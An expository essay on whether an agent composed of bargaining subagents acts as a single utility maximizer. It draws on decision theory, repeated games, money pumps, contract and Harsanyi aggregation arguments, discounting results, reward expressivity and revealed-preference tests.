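# Whether an agent made of bargaining subagents behaves like a single utility maximizer

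## Composite agents, utility functions and repeated games

A composite agent is an agent whose choices result from the interaction of its parts, called subagents. Each subagent has its own preferences and some control over what the whole does. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives the example of a two-member committee that holds a pizza and is sometimes offered a different one in exchange. One member prefers pizza with pepperoni, regardless of mushrooms, and the other prefers pizza with mushrooms, regardless of pepperoni. The committee makes a trade only if neither member objects. It will therefore trade plain cheese for pepperoni, and pepperoni for a pizza with both toppings. But it will not trade pepperoni for mushroom, because the first member vetoes the trade, or mushroom for pepperoni, because the second member does.

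Someone who watched these trades without knowing about the committee would struggle to tell which topping the agent prefers. The agent keeps the topping it has, so what it eats depends on what it started with. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would switch back and forth as long as switching cost nothing.

The members of that committee can only veto. In most composites that people care about, such as markets and households, the members can also do each other favours or withhold them, and they expect to meet again. One person can also count as a composite over time, because the self who sets the alarm and the self who switches it off the next morning want different things.

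Some AI systems have this structure by design. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, discuss the actor-critic system, a standard design in machine learning. The critic learns to predict how much reward an action will bring, and the actor picks actions that the critic scores highly. Neither aims at reward, since the actor does well when its scores are high and the critic does well when its predictions are accurate. Yet the pair behaves much like a single agent pursuing reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues work out when several agents can be faithfully described as one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a single neural network as a composition of agents. On its account, an agent benefits from joining the group if its expected welfare is at least as high under the group's combined beliefs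 as under its own.

### Utility functions and the four axioms

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When nothing is uncertain, only the order of the numbers matters. When chance is involved, their spacing matters too, and the usual way to measure it is to offer the agent gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0, Cardiff has utility 1, and the traveller finds Bangkok for certain exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility then equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4).

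John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s which agents one can describe in this way. Their theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms, on preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, that stays true when the same chance of some third option C dilutes both.
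- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be described as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Because these choices are arbitrary for each subagent, the theorem provides no way to compare one subagent's gain with another's loss, and therefore no way to add them into a total for the composite agent.

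The pizza committee violates completeness, because it ranks neither topping above the other and is not indifferent between them. Whether this is a defect is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgments an agent has but does not require it to have a judgment about everything. For economists who identify preference with choice, completeness follows automatically, since an agent that must choose will choose something. But the committee is a difficult case for them, because its choices reveal a preference for whichever topping it already has. Independence can fail as well. If two subagents want the same indivisible prize, the composite may prefer tossing a coin to giving the prize outright to either one, but no expected utility maximizer strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes.

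Here, an agent is coherent if one fixed utility function can describe its choices over a stated set of outcomes. The definition is limited to a stated set because, without some restriction, every agent would count as coherent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number, is compatible with any behaviour. Such a function is therefore no help in predicting what an agent will do.

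### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Now change the pizza case so that the two subagents need each other. Every evening the pepperoni lover can go out for mushrooms and the mushroom lover can go out for pepperoni. A trip costs the subagent that makes it one unit of utility and is worth two units to the other. An evening with plain pizza and no trips is worth one unit to each. Going out is cooperating; staying in is defecting. The payoffs are as follows, with the first subagent's number first:

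| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs taken from Ray's lecture notes *Repeated Games* (2006). Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Each subagent does better by defecting whatever the other does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

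A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because both players prefer mutual cooperation. Arbital, an online reference site that uses the same payoffs in dollars, says the game is interesting because its equilibrium is inefficient.

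Efficiency is a weak standard, though. The outcomes in which one subagent makes the trip and the other stays in are also Pareto efficient, since any change would leave the lone defector worse off. A composite may therefore be efficient even if one subagent permanently exploits another. With these payoffs, at least, subagents do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily, because alternating between 3 and 0 averages 1.5 a round and steady cooperation brings 2.

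In 1950 John Nash defined what is now called the Nash equilibrium and proved that every finite game has at least one, provided that players may randomize. Play could stay at an equilibrium once it got there, but Nash's proof doesn't show that players will reach one. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove that no process of gradual adjustment that meets a few basic conditions leads to Nash equilibria in every game.

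### Playing again tomorrow

An agent's subagents usually deal with each other more than once. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game, called the stage game, in every round, and each can see what happened in earlier rounds. A strategy in the repeated game specifies a move for the first round and a move after every possible history of play, including histories that would never occur if the player followed the strategy.

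Game theorists compare streams of payoffs using a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of each round relative to the one before. A payoff one round away counts δ times its face value, and a payoff two rounds away δ² times. With δ = 0.9, a subagent that expects 2 every evening forever has a stream worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. Many authors, including Ray, multiply the sum by 1 − δ, which turns the 20 back into 2 and puts the repeated game on the same scale as a single round.

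A discount factor can represent impatience or doubt about whether there will be another round. If the relationship has a 90 percent chance of surviving each evening, it will last ten evenings on average, and a perfectly patient subagent will weigh the future as an impatient one with δ = 0.9 would. Nash noted this equivalence in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997).

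Whether the subagents cooperate can depend on whether they know when the game will end. Suppose they know that they will share exactly a hundred evenings. On the hundredth, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. On the ninety-ninth, both know that they will defect the next evening whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier evening, so they defect from the first. Ray notes that the same happens in any game repeated a known number of times if the stage game has only one Nash equilibrium.

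People do not play this way. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the two did not simply defect throughout. More generally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, people behave about the same in long games with a known end as in games without one, except in the last few rounds. The backward argument needs each player to be certain of the other's rationality, and to remain certain even after seeing the other do something the argument rules out. That is a lot to ask. If nobody knows which round is the last, the argument has nowhere to start, and cooperation can survive among players who care only about their own payoffs. (How much can survive is the subject of the folk theorem, by which sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs above the worst the others could force on them.)

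Cooperation in such cases depends on what would happen if someone stopped cooperating, and Nash equilibrium is too permissive about plans for situations that never arise. Suppose two players always defect. Now change one player's plan so that it still defects, but would switch to cooperating for good if it ever cooperated once. The two plans still form a Nash equilibrium, because that player never starts cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if it did cooperate once by mistake, sticking to its plan would be foolish against an opponent who always defects.

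In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten defended a stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, that excludes such plans. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by deviating alone after any history, including histories that never occur. This is the natural requirement for subagents who hold each other to a bargain. Suppose the pepperoni lover threatens never to fetch mushrooms again after a single missed trip. The other subagent should take the threat seriously only if carrying it out would be the pepperoni lover's best choice once the trip had been missed.

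### Money pumps

Repeated play explains how subagents with different aims might work together, but not how the composite chooses or whether it is flawed if no utility function fits its choices. The classic argument that it would be flawed is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells the original story. In 1955, a dean has offered a scholar contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The scholar prefers C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, and pays the dean $20 to switch. But the scholar prefers B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C, and pays another $20. Since A is more prestigious than B for only slightly less money, the scholar then pays a third $20 to return to A, ending up with the original contract and $60 poorer. In general, an agent falls to a money pump when it ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The argument has force only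 if the agent knows all the offers in advance. But an agent that knows them may see where the first trade leads and decline it, so the simple version needs repair.

A group can have the scholar's problem even though none of its members does. Gustafsson mentions an old example from voting theory, which carries over to the dean's office if we imagine three subagents who decide by majority. One ranks the contracts A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three subagents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and the dean can collect payment for trades that lead back to the starting contract. The pizza committee avoids this problem because it needs unanimity. It moves only when no member objects, so it cannot trade its way back to where it began and leave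 a member worse off. Neither composite maximizes a utility function, but only the one that decides by majority can be exploited in this way.

### Two questions about the whole

Asking whether a composite of bargaining subagents behaves like a single utility maximizer therefore involves two questions. The first is whether cooperation among the subagents makes the composite coherent. The second is whether, if it does not, the composite loses anything by its own standards.

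Anyone who wants to predict the composite needs to answer the first question. If one fixed utility function describes its choices, an observer can estimate that function from past behaviour and apply it to new situations. If not, the observer also needs to know something about the composite's internal state. Wentworth's example is financial markets, which in general have no utility function even though they are the standard example of a system that is hard to exploit. The distribution of wealth among traders depends on the path the market has taken, so two markets facing identical prices can hold different portfolios.

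The second question requires a definition of loss for the composite when its subagents disagree about what is good. The least controversial standard is Pareto efficiency, under which the composite has lost something if an available alternative would have been better for some subagent and worse for none. A composite can be wasteful by this standard and still behave coherently. If two subagents defect every evening, an observer could easily fit a utility function to the pair's behavior, even though each subagent gets one unit less every evening than if both cooperated.

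A familiar argument holds that a system either maximizes some utility function or wastes resources, and that competition and natural selection punish waste, so the systems that survive should look like utility maximizers. If a composite can be incoherent without wasting anything, the argument does not apply to it. Wentworth makes this objection, on the ground that selection against waste does not in itself rule out dependence on the past. The question has practical importance for AI because, as Jørgensen and colleagues describe, several simple systems could inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has individually. People who hope to control such a collective need to know whether it has one stable set of goals or a bargain among its members that could shift.

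## The argument that contracts turn subagents into one maximizer

The pizza committee maximizes no utility function, yet nobody can use it as a money pump. *Why Subagents?* generalizes this. For any preferences without cycles over finitely many outcomes, some committee of utility maximizers, each with a veto, makes exactly the choices those preferences call for. The committee can be found by placing the outcomes in a space with enough dimensions that the agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first is higher along every dimension. Each dimension is then one member's utility. One dimension is enough when preferences are complete, but the pizza committee needs two.

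The same method works for agents whose choices depend on their past. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Treating "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states makes these preferences consistent. But the traveller can't move from one of these states to the other and so has no preference between them, and a committee with vetoes can represent this missing preference. A market likewise has no preference between two distributions of wealth, because its traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth.

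### What a committee with vetoes passes up

Four years later Wentworth withdrew the claim that such a committee need not lose anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, had argued that being impossible to money-pump is a weak standard. A capable agent should also take a guaranteed gain, which a committee with vetoes can fail to do.

Suppose Alice and Bob make up a market for peppers and mushrooms, and someone offers them two deals. In the first, Alice gives up one pepper and Bob receives two mushrooms. In the second, Alice receives three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first deal and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have had as many mushrooms as before. Alice could then have given Bob one of the peppers, leaving each of them with one more pepper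 than they started with.

Soares thinks that agents who value peppers will find some way to collect these two peppers, through side payments or an advance agreement, and that a group of such agents therefore acts as one agent. The group has preferences about who holds what, because its members care about more than the market's total stock. The claim is about capable agents. Organs that compete for the body's energy can't make side deals, and many existing systems leave gains like these uncollected.

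### The pizza contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, worked the argument out with a new pizza example. The subagents are John and David, who have to share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David will get three offers, each to swap their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David ranks anchovy above those two toppings and John ranks it below them. So John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

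No utility function fits these preferences. If the lack of a preference meant indifference, mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but the pair of subagents prefers pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, John and David sign a contract. John will no longer veto trades from mushroom to anchovy, and in exchange David will no longer veto trades from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Whether both gain depends on how often each has to give way. Suppose one offer remains, and the pair is equally likely to be holding mushroom or anchovy. The offer will be pepperoni with probability 60 percent, anchovy with probability 20 percent and cheese with probability 20 percent. David would be three times as likely as John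 to have to give way, and the contract would leave him worse off than no contract.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. When the two sign, a random draw determines whether each promise binds, with probabilities chosen so that the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. Here John's promise should always bind and David's should bind one time in three:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
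|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Both promises always bind | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| David's binds one time in three | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.4 | 1.9 |

In the last row, the contract's only effect is to move ten percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, which both subagents prefer.

The general argument has the same form. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Such an agent can agree to swap A for C with one probability and C for B with another. Raising the first probability makes C more frequent and raising the second makes it less frequent, so some combination keeps C as frequent as before while making B more frequent and A less frequent. An agent with strongly incomplete preferences can therefore always do better by its own preferences. If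 preferences are not strongly incomplete, the outcomes fall into groups, with no preference inside a group and a consistent preference between any two groups. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent maximizes utility unless it follows a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that does worse than another available plan by the agent's own preferences.

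That conclusion rests on the assumption that trading has a small cost, so that a refusal to trade in either direction counts as indifference. The assumption matters more once outcomes can differ slightly. When David's promise doesn't bind, he will refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni, or even for pepperoni plus a penny. The pair prefers pepperoni plus a penny to pepperoni alone but ranks neither against anchovy, so its preferences are strongly incomplete again and it needs another contract. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also disputes the veto rule itself, objecting that agents with incomplete preferences can choose by other rules. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that some such agents that plan ahead avoid dominated strategies without completing their preferences.

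### What the contract takes for granted

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and name several places where it might fail. In their example, an offer applies to whatever pizza the pair has. If each offer instead specified which topping to give up as well as which to receive, the pair might accept a mushroom pizza they liked less because some vegetarians nearby were trading sausage pizza for mushroom. Each subagent would then have to value a topping by what it could later be traded for, and that value would fall as fewer offers remained or if the subagents learned that the vegetarians had gone home. The contract would need to specify a policy, because a fixed ranking of toppings would go out of date.

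The subagents also think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. This makes sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets their preferences beforehand, but it is strange behavior for subagents acting on their own. John and David must also have the same beliefs about which offers are coming, because odds that look balanced to one may look like a bad deal to the other. Finally, they have to agree on one of the many contracts that would help them both, and they may fail to.

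Economists have a well-known reason to expect such failures. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who each know only what an object is worth to themselves. They assumed that each value could lie anywhere in some range and that the two ranges overlap. They proved that, without an outside subsidy, no bargaining procedure that both would enter voluntarily can produce a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

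They also calculated that if both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the procedure with the largest expected gains produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. The buyer and seller simultaneously name prices, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The buyer bids below their true value and the seller asks for more than theirs, so they miss sales when their values are close. About 44 percent of the worthwhile sales never happen, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders lose only about 16 percent of the possible gain.

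The pizza contract is less exposed to this problem because moving probability from mushroom to pepperoni helps both subagents however strongly they feel. Each needs to know only how the other ranks the toppings. But if David can't be sure of John's ranking, John could pretend to dislike anchovy to win a concession for accepting it, and David has the same incentive. The theorem also doesn't rule out every such bargain. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale.

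### The promise John has no reason to keep

Even if John and David know everything about each other and have agreed on the odds, they still have to do what they promised. In the example with a single remaining offer, suppose they have signed the contract, are holding a mushroom pizza, and are offered anchovy. The contract requires John to accept, which takes him from 2 to 1. He gets nothing in return, because David's promise would have applied only if they had been holding anchovy. David will also have no later offer on which to reward John for accepting or punish him for refusing, so John will use his veto if he still has it.

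David's promise fails in the same way, since keeping it would take him from 3 to 2. Both can see this before they sign, so neither has reason to believe the other. They therefore end up with the outcome in the first row of the table.

Earlier offers do not help as long as John and David both know which offer is the last. They have exactly three offers, so cooperation unravels backwards from the third, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma played over exactly a hundred evenings.

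So the step from mushroom to anchovy needs enforcement, which the contract assumes. Wentworth and Lorell treat contracting, precommitting and self-modifying as more or less interchangeable, but these have different requirements. A designer who edits the preferences in advance can delete John's veto. Traders in a market can go to court to enforce a contract. Subagents with neither a designer nor a court can rely only on how they will treat each other later, which may be enough if none of them knows which offer will be the last.

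The example with the peppers has the same difficulty. After the first deal, Bob has two mushrooms, and he can keep them by vetoing the second deal. Standard game theory assumes that each player makes the best available move at every point, so it gives Bob no reason to go through with the second deal. Soares thought that sufficiently intelligent agents would honour such agreements without being forced to, because they would use a better decision theory than the one economists assume.

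### Perfect enforcement and Harsanyi's weighted sum

Suppose something enforces agreements perfectly, and the subagents can commit to any joint policy, including one that begins with a random draw. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what an efficient agreement must then look like.

Every policy gives the first subagent some expected utility and the second subagent some expected utility, so one can plot it as a point on a graph. Because the subagents can randomize between any two policies, every point on the line between two available points is available too. The available points therefore form a region without dents. At any efficient point on its edge one can draw a straight line that has the whole region on one side, and the slope of this line gives a weight for each subagent. The weights w¹ and w² are never negative and add up to 1, and the efficient policy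 maximizes

w¹ · E¹[U¹] + w² · E²[U²],

where U¹ and U² are the two utility functions and E¹ and E² are expectations according to each subagent's own beliefs. If the beliefs are the same, then so are the expectations, and the policy maximizes the expected value of a single function, w¹U¹ + w²U². This is the formula of the economist John Harsanyi, who held that a group should maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A composite agent that follows it is coherent over the outcomes its subagents care about.

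The randomized pizza contract fits the formula if David has weight 2/3 and John 1/3. Mushroom then scores 4/3, while anchovy and pepperoni score 7/3 each. An agent with these scores always gives up mushroom for anchovy, as John promised to do. It is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so David's random draw only breaks a tie. With equal weights, pepperoni scores higher than anchovy, so David must accept that swap every time, as in the contract that left him worse off.

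The formula does not determine which weights the subagents will settle on. As Critch notes, even a policy that maximizes one player's utility and ignores the other is Pareto efficient.

### Subagents who disagree about the facts

With shared beliefs and perfect enforcement, then, the contract argument reaches its conclusion. Critch's main result concerns subagents who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They build a machine to act for both of them. After the machine has taken the actions a and made the observations o, an efficient policy picks the next action to maximize

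w¹ · P¹(o | do(a)) · E¹[U¹ | o, a] + w² · P²(o | do(a)) · E²[U² | o, a].

The new terms, P¹ and P², are the probabilities that each subagent's beliefs assigned to the machine's observations, given its actions. (The "do" marks the actions as chosen, so they don't count as evidence.) If one subagent's beliefs assigned the observations twice the probability that the other's did, its relative weight doubles. From then on, the machine gives more weight to that subagent's goals as well as its forecasts.

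Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake for its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will show green. Each gets 20 if the robot always splits the cake, but expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 if it gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green. No fixed pair of weights produces this second policy. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, she always gets the whole cake, if it is below 1/3, Bob does, and in between the robot always splits it. The formula with shifting weights does produce the policy, because if the weights start equal and the camera shows red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob.

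Alice and Bob have in effect placed a bet, and the robot enforces it. They need the robot, or something like it, because the loser would want to back out. Subagents who learned from each other's opinions would have less to bet on, so the effect depends on disagreements that remain after discussion.

An observer who expected a fixed balance between Alice's interests and Bob's would be surprised each time the weights moved. Critch's proof still describes the robot as a single maximizer. In the proof, an invisible coin decides at the start whether the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the right one, or the world works as Bob believes and his is. The robot acts as if it were trying to find out which way the coin landed. Critch says the coin is a fiction, but it lets one utility function with a hidden variable describe everything the robot does.

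### Subagents who differ in patience

Agreement about the facts isn't enough if the subagents discount the future differently. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. They consume everything jointly and decide by adding up their utilities. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 and 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5. If both options are moved back a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait. Neither has changed their mind, since Constantine always favours the earlier option and Patience the later one. But each day's delay cuts the value Constantine places on a reward by half and the value Patience places on it by only a fifth, so Patience has more influence over later choices.

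Giving the group an average discount factor to avoid the reversal can make it reject a change that every member wants. Jackson and Yariv show this with an extreme pair, one of whom cares only about the first period while the other cares about all periods equally. Suppose they can have either 10 units in each of three periods, or 11 units in the first, 4 in the second and 16 in the third. The first member prefers the second plan because it gives 11 units in the first period instead of 10, and the other member prefers it because it adds up to 31 instead of 30. A group that used the average discount factor of 1/2 would choose the first plan, because it would value that plan at 17.5 and the second at 17.

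They consider smooth collective utility functions that respect unanimity, meaning that the group never rejects what all its members prefer. They prove that if the members have different discount factors, such a function can be time consistent only if it follows one member's preferences and ignores everyone else's. The version published in 2015 states that, when discount factors differ, every efficient way of combining utility functions without a dictator is time inconsistent.

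The theorem depends on what counts as time consistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, point out that Jackson and Yariv combine two requirements. The first is that the group's ranking of two plans stays the same when both are delayed. The second, which Millner and Heal call time invariance, is that the group ranks the plans ahead of it in the same way on every date. In the ordinary sense, a group is time consistent if it later carries out the plan it made at the start. A group without a dictator can do this by giving up time invariance, but each member's weight has to shrink over time in line with that member's discount factor.

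Constantine and Patience begin with equal weights. A day later their weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8. When they compare 10 units now with 15 tomorrow, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they wait, as they had planned. After ten days Constantine has less than 1 percent of the total weight. Millner and Heal argue that resetting the weights can be harsher than letting them diverge like this. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ten years later Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who reset their weights to equal would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada.

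A couple that sticks to its original plan maximizes one fixed function, which scores whole streams of consumption counted from the day of the agreement. Someone who saw only the couple's options each morning would see them take the 10 on the first day and wait for the 15 on every day after that. The plan also needs enforcing, because by the second day Constantine would rather have the 10 and would gain by reopening the agreement on equal terms.

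## Which choices one utility function can describe

Whether one utility function can describe the couple's choices depends on what the function scores. Many patterns of choice don't fit any function that scores only the final outcome, but every pattern fits some function that scores the entire course of events.

### Final outcomes

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* explains the narrow case with a game. A player starts with a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Only the final number earns points. From 23, the player can reach 25, 22 or 70, or stay at 23 by trying to double it.

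To play well, one has to know the value of each number at each turn, meaning the best score still reachable from it. The value of holding 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest of the values of 23, 25, 22 and 70 at turn 6. This is a Bellman equation, and it holds whichever final numbers earn the points. If it fails anywhere, the values don't belong to any utility function over final numbers, so someone who could read a player's values could spot the inconsistency without knowing the player's goal.

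No utility function can describe strict preferences that form a cycle. Suppose an agent always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. If these preferences are strict, the cookie would have to be worth more than itself. A utility function can describe these swaps if the agent finds all three equally good, but with enough cycles of this kind, the function would have to assign the same utility to everything.

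### Outcomes and the present state

The pizza committee's preferences have no cycles, but once money is involved, no utility function over final outcomes describes its choices. If it holds pepperoni, it refuses mushroom plus a penny, and if it holds mushroom, it refuses pepperoni plus a penny. The toppings can't be tied, because the committee would then accept the extra penny. A utility function that also depends on which pizza the committee has now can describe these choices by scoring pepperoni higher when the committee holds pepperoni and mushroom higher when it holds mushroom.

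Even then, one utility function can't describe every pattern of behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can give a learning machine by attaching a reward to each action in each state. The machine maximizes its total reward, with later rewards discounted. In an example adapted from the paper, the machine alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right button. The designer wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms and doesn't mind which button it presses in which room. No reward function makes these two policies optimal and no others. If left-then-right and right-then-left are both optimal, then both buttons are optimal in each room, so pressing left in both rooms is optimal too.

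Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

The two-room task becomes possible if the state includes the last button pressed, because the designer can then reward the machine for pressing the other one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also reports that a simple procedure for constructing extra state resolves the example. Using several reward functions at once helps too, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that together they can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate sets. Similarly, two utility functions with vetoes can describe the pizza committee's choices, which a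 single utility function cannot.

### Whole histories

Adding more and more of the past to the state eventually gives a utility function over whole histories. Every policy maximizes some function of this kind, and the proof is short. Let an agent act for T rounds and follow a policy π, which specifies an action π(h) after every possible history h. Define a utility function that awards one point in each round in which the agent takes the action π(h), and no points otherwise. An agent that follows π collects T points, and one that ever departs from it collects fewer. So π maximizes this function, and the proof assumed nothing about π. (If actions can prolong the game, an agent might depart once to collect more points later, so the function should pay nothing after a first departure.)

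The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this argument in 2018 against the idea that coherence theorems show that advanced AI will pursue goals. A robot that twitches at random maximizes a utility function that ranks those exact twitches highest. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. The scholar who paid the dean $60 to end up with the original contract also maximizes some utility function, since one exists that ranks that sequence of events highest. We therefore can't infer anything about what an agent does from the fact that it has a utility function over histories.

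The proof is about behaviour. An agent's preferences between gambles over histories could still violate the independence axiom, but this would be hard to observe. Only one history ever happens, and no one can offer the agent the same choice twice, because the first offer is already part of the history when the second is made.

### Tests an agent can fail

Once the list of outcomes is fixed, an agent's choices may not fit any single utility function. The simplest test is to offer the agent the same menu twice. A utility maximizer should choose the same thing both times unless it is indifferent. The pizza committee fails this test if the outcomes are just toppings, because it keeps whichever topping it already has.

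Another test is to remove an option that the agent did not choose, which should not change its choice. The three subagents who vote on the dean's contracts fail this test because their majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose they choose A when all three contracts are available. If the dean withdraws B, a majority will choose C over A. The same thing happens if they choose B or C at first, because each contract loses to one of the others.

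An agent that chooses one option from every possible menu, and always passes the removal test, must also have transitive preferences. If it picks A from A, B and C, it must still pick A when either B or C is removed, so it prefers A to both. If its preferences formed a cycle, each option would lose to one of the others, and the agent could not pick any of the three without failing the test. Its choices therefore follow a ranking, and if the number of options is finite, giving higher-ranked options higher numbers produces a utility function.

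Agents that make plans face another test, dynamic consistency, which requires them to carry out their plans unless they learn something new. Constantine and Patience fail this test if they go back to equal weights every morning.

### Shopping at changing prices

Shoppers rarely face the same menu twice, because prices and budgets change. Economists use a test that allows for this, called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a household buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, the first is revealed preferred to the second. If the other bundle would have cost less, the first is strictly revealed preferred. GARP forbids chains in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

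A theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat from 1967 shows what the axiom achieves. For any finite list of purchases at positive prices, these statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some utility function rates each purchased bundle at least as highly as every bundle the household could have afforded, and any bundle has a slightly different one nearby that the household would like better.
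- There is a number uᵏ and a positive number λᵏ for each purchase k such that, for every pair of purchases, uʲ ≤ uᵏ + λᵏ pᵏ · (xʲ − xᵏ), where pᵏ are the prices and xᵏ is the bundle.

The requirement that something nearby is always better rules out the constant function, which would fit any purchases. The numbers uᵏ are utilities, and λᵏ is the extra utility of one more dollar at purchase k. If GARP holds, some utility function that fits the purchases is also continuous, increasing and concave.

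An example from Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, has three goods and these two purchases:

| | Cost at prices (2, 1, 4) | Cost at prices (2, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2), bought at the first prices | 11 | 7 |
| (1, 2, 1), bought at the second prices | 8 | 9 |

The household could have saved 3 on the first occasion and 2 on the second by buying the other bundle. Each bundle is therefore revealed strictly preferred to the other, which violates GARP. Adding Afriat's inequalities for the two purchases cancels the utilities and leaves 3λ¹ + 2λ² ≤ 0, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

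*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposes measuring how bad such a violation is by the money a trader could extract. A hypothetical trader could buy each bundle at the prices of the other occasion, for 7 and 8, and sell it to the household for the 11 and 9 that it actually paid, making a profit of 5. The money pump index divides this profit by the household's spending, which gives 5/(11 + 9) = 25 percent. The index doesn't predict that anyone will take the money.

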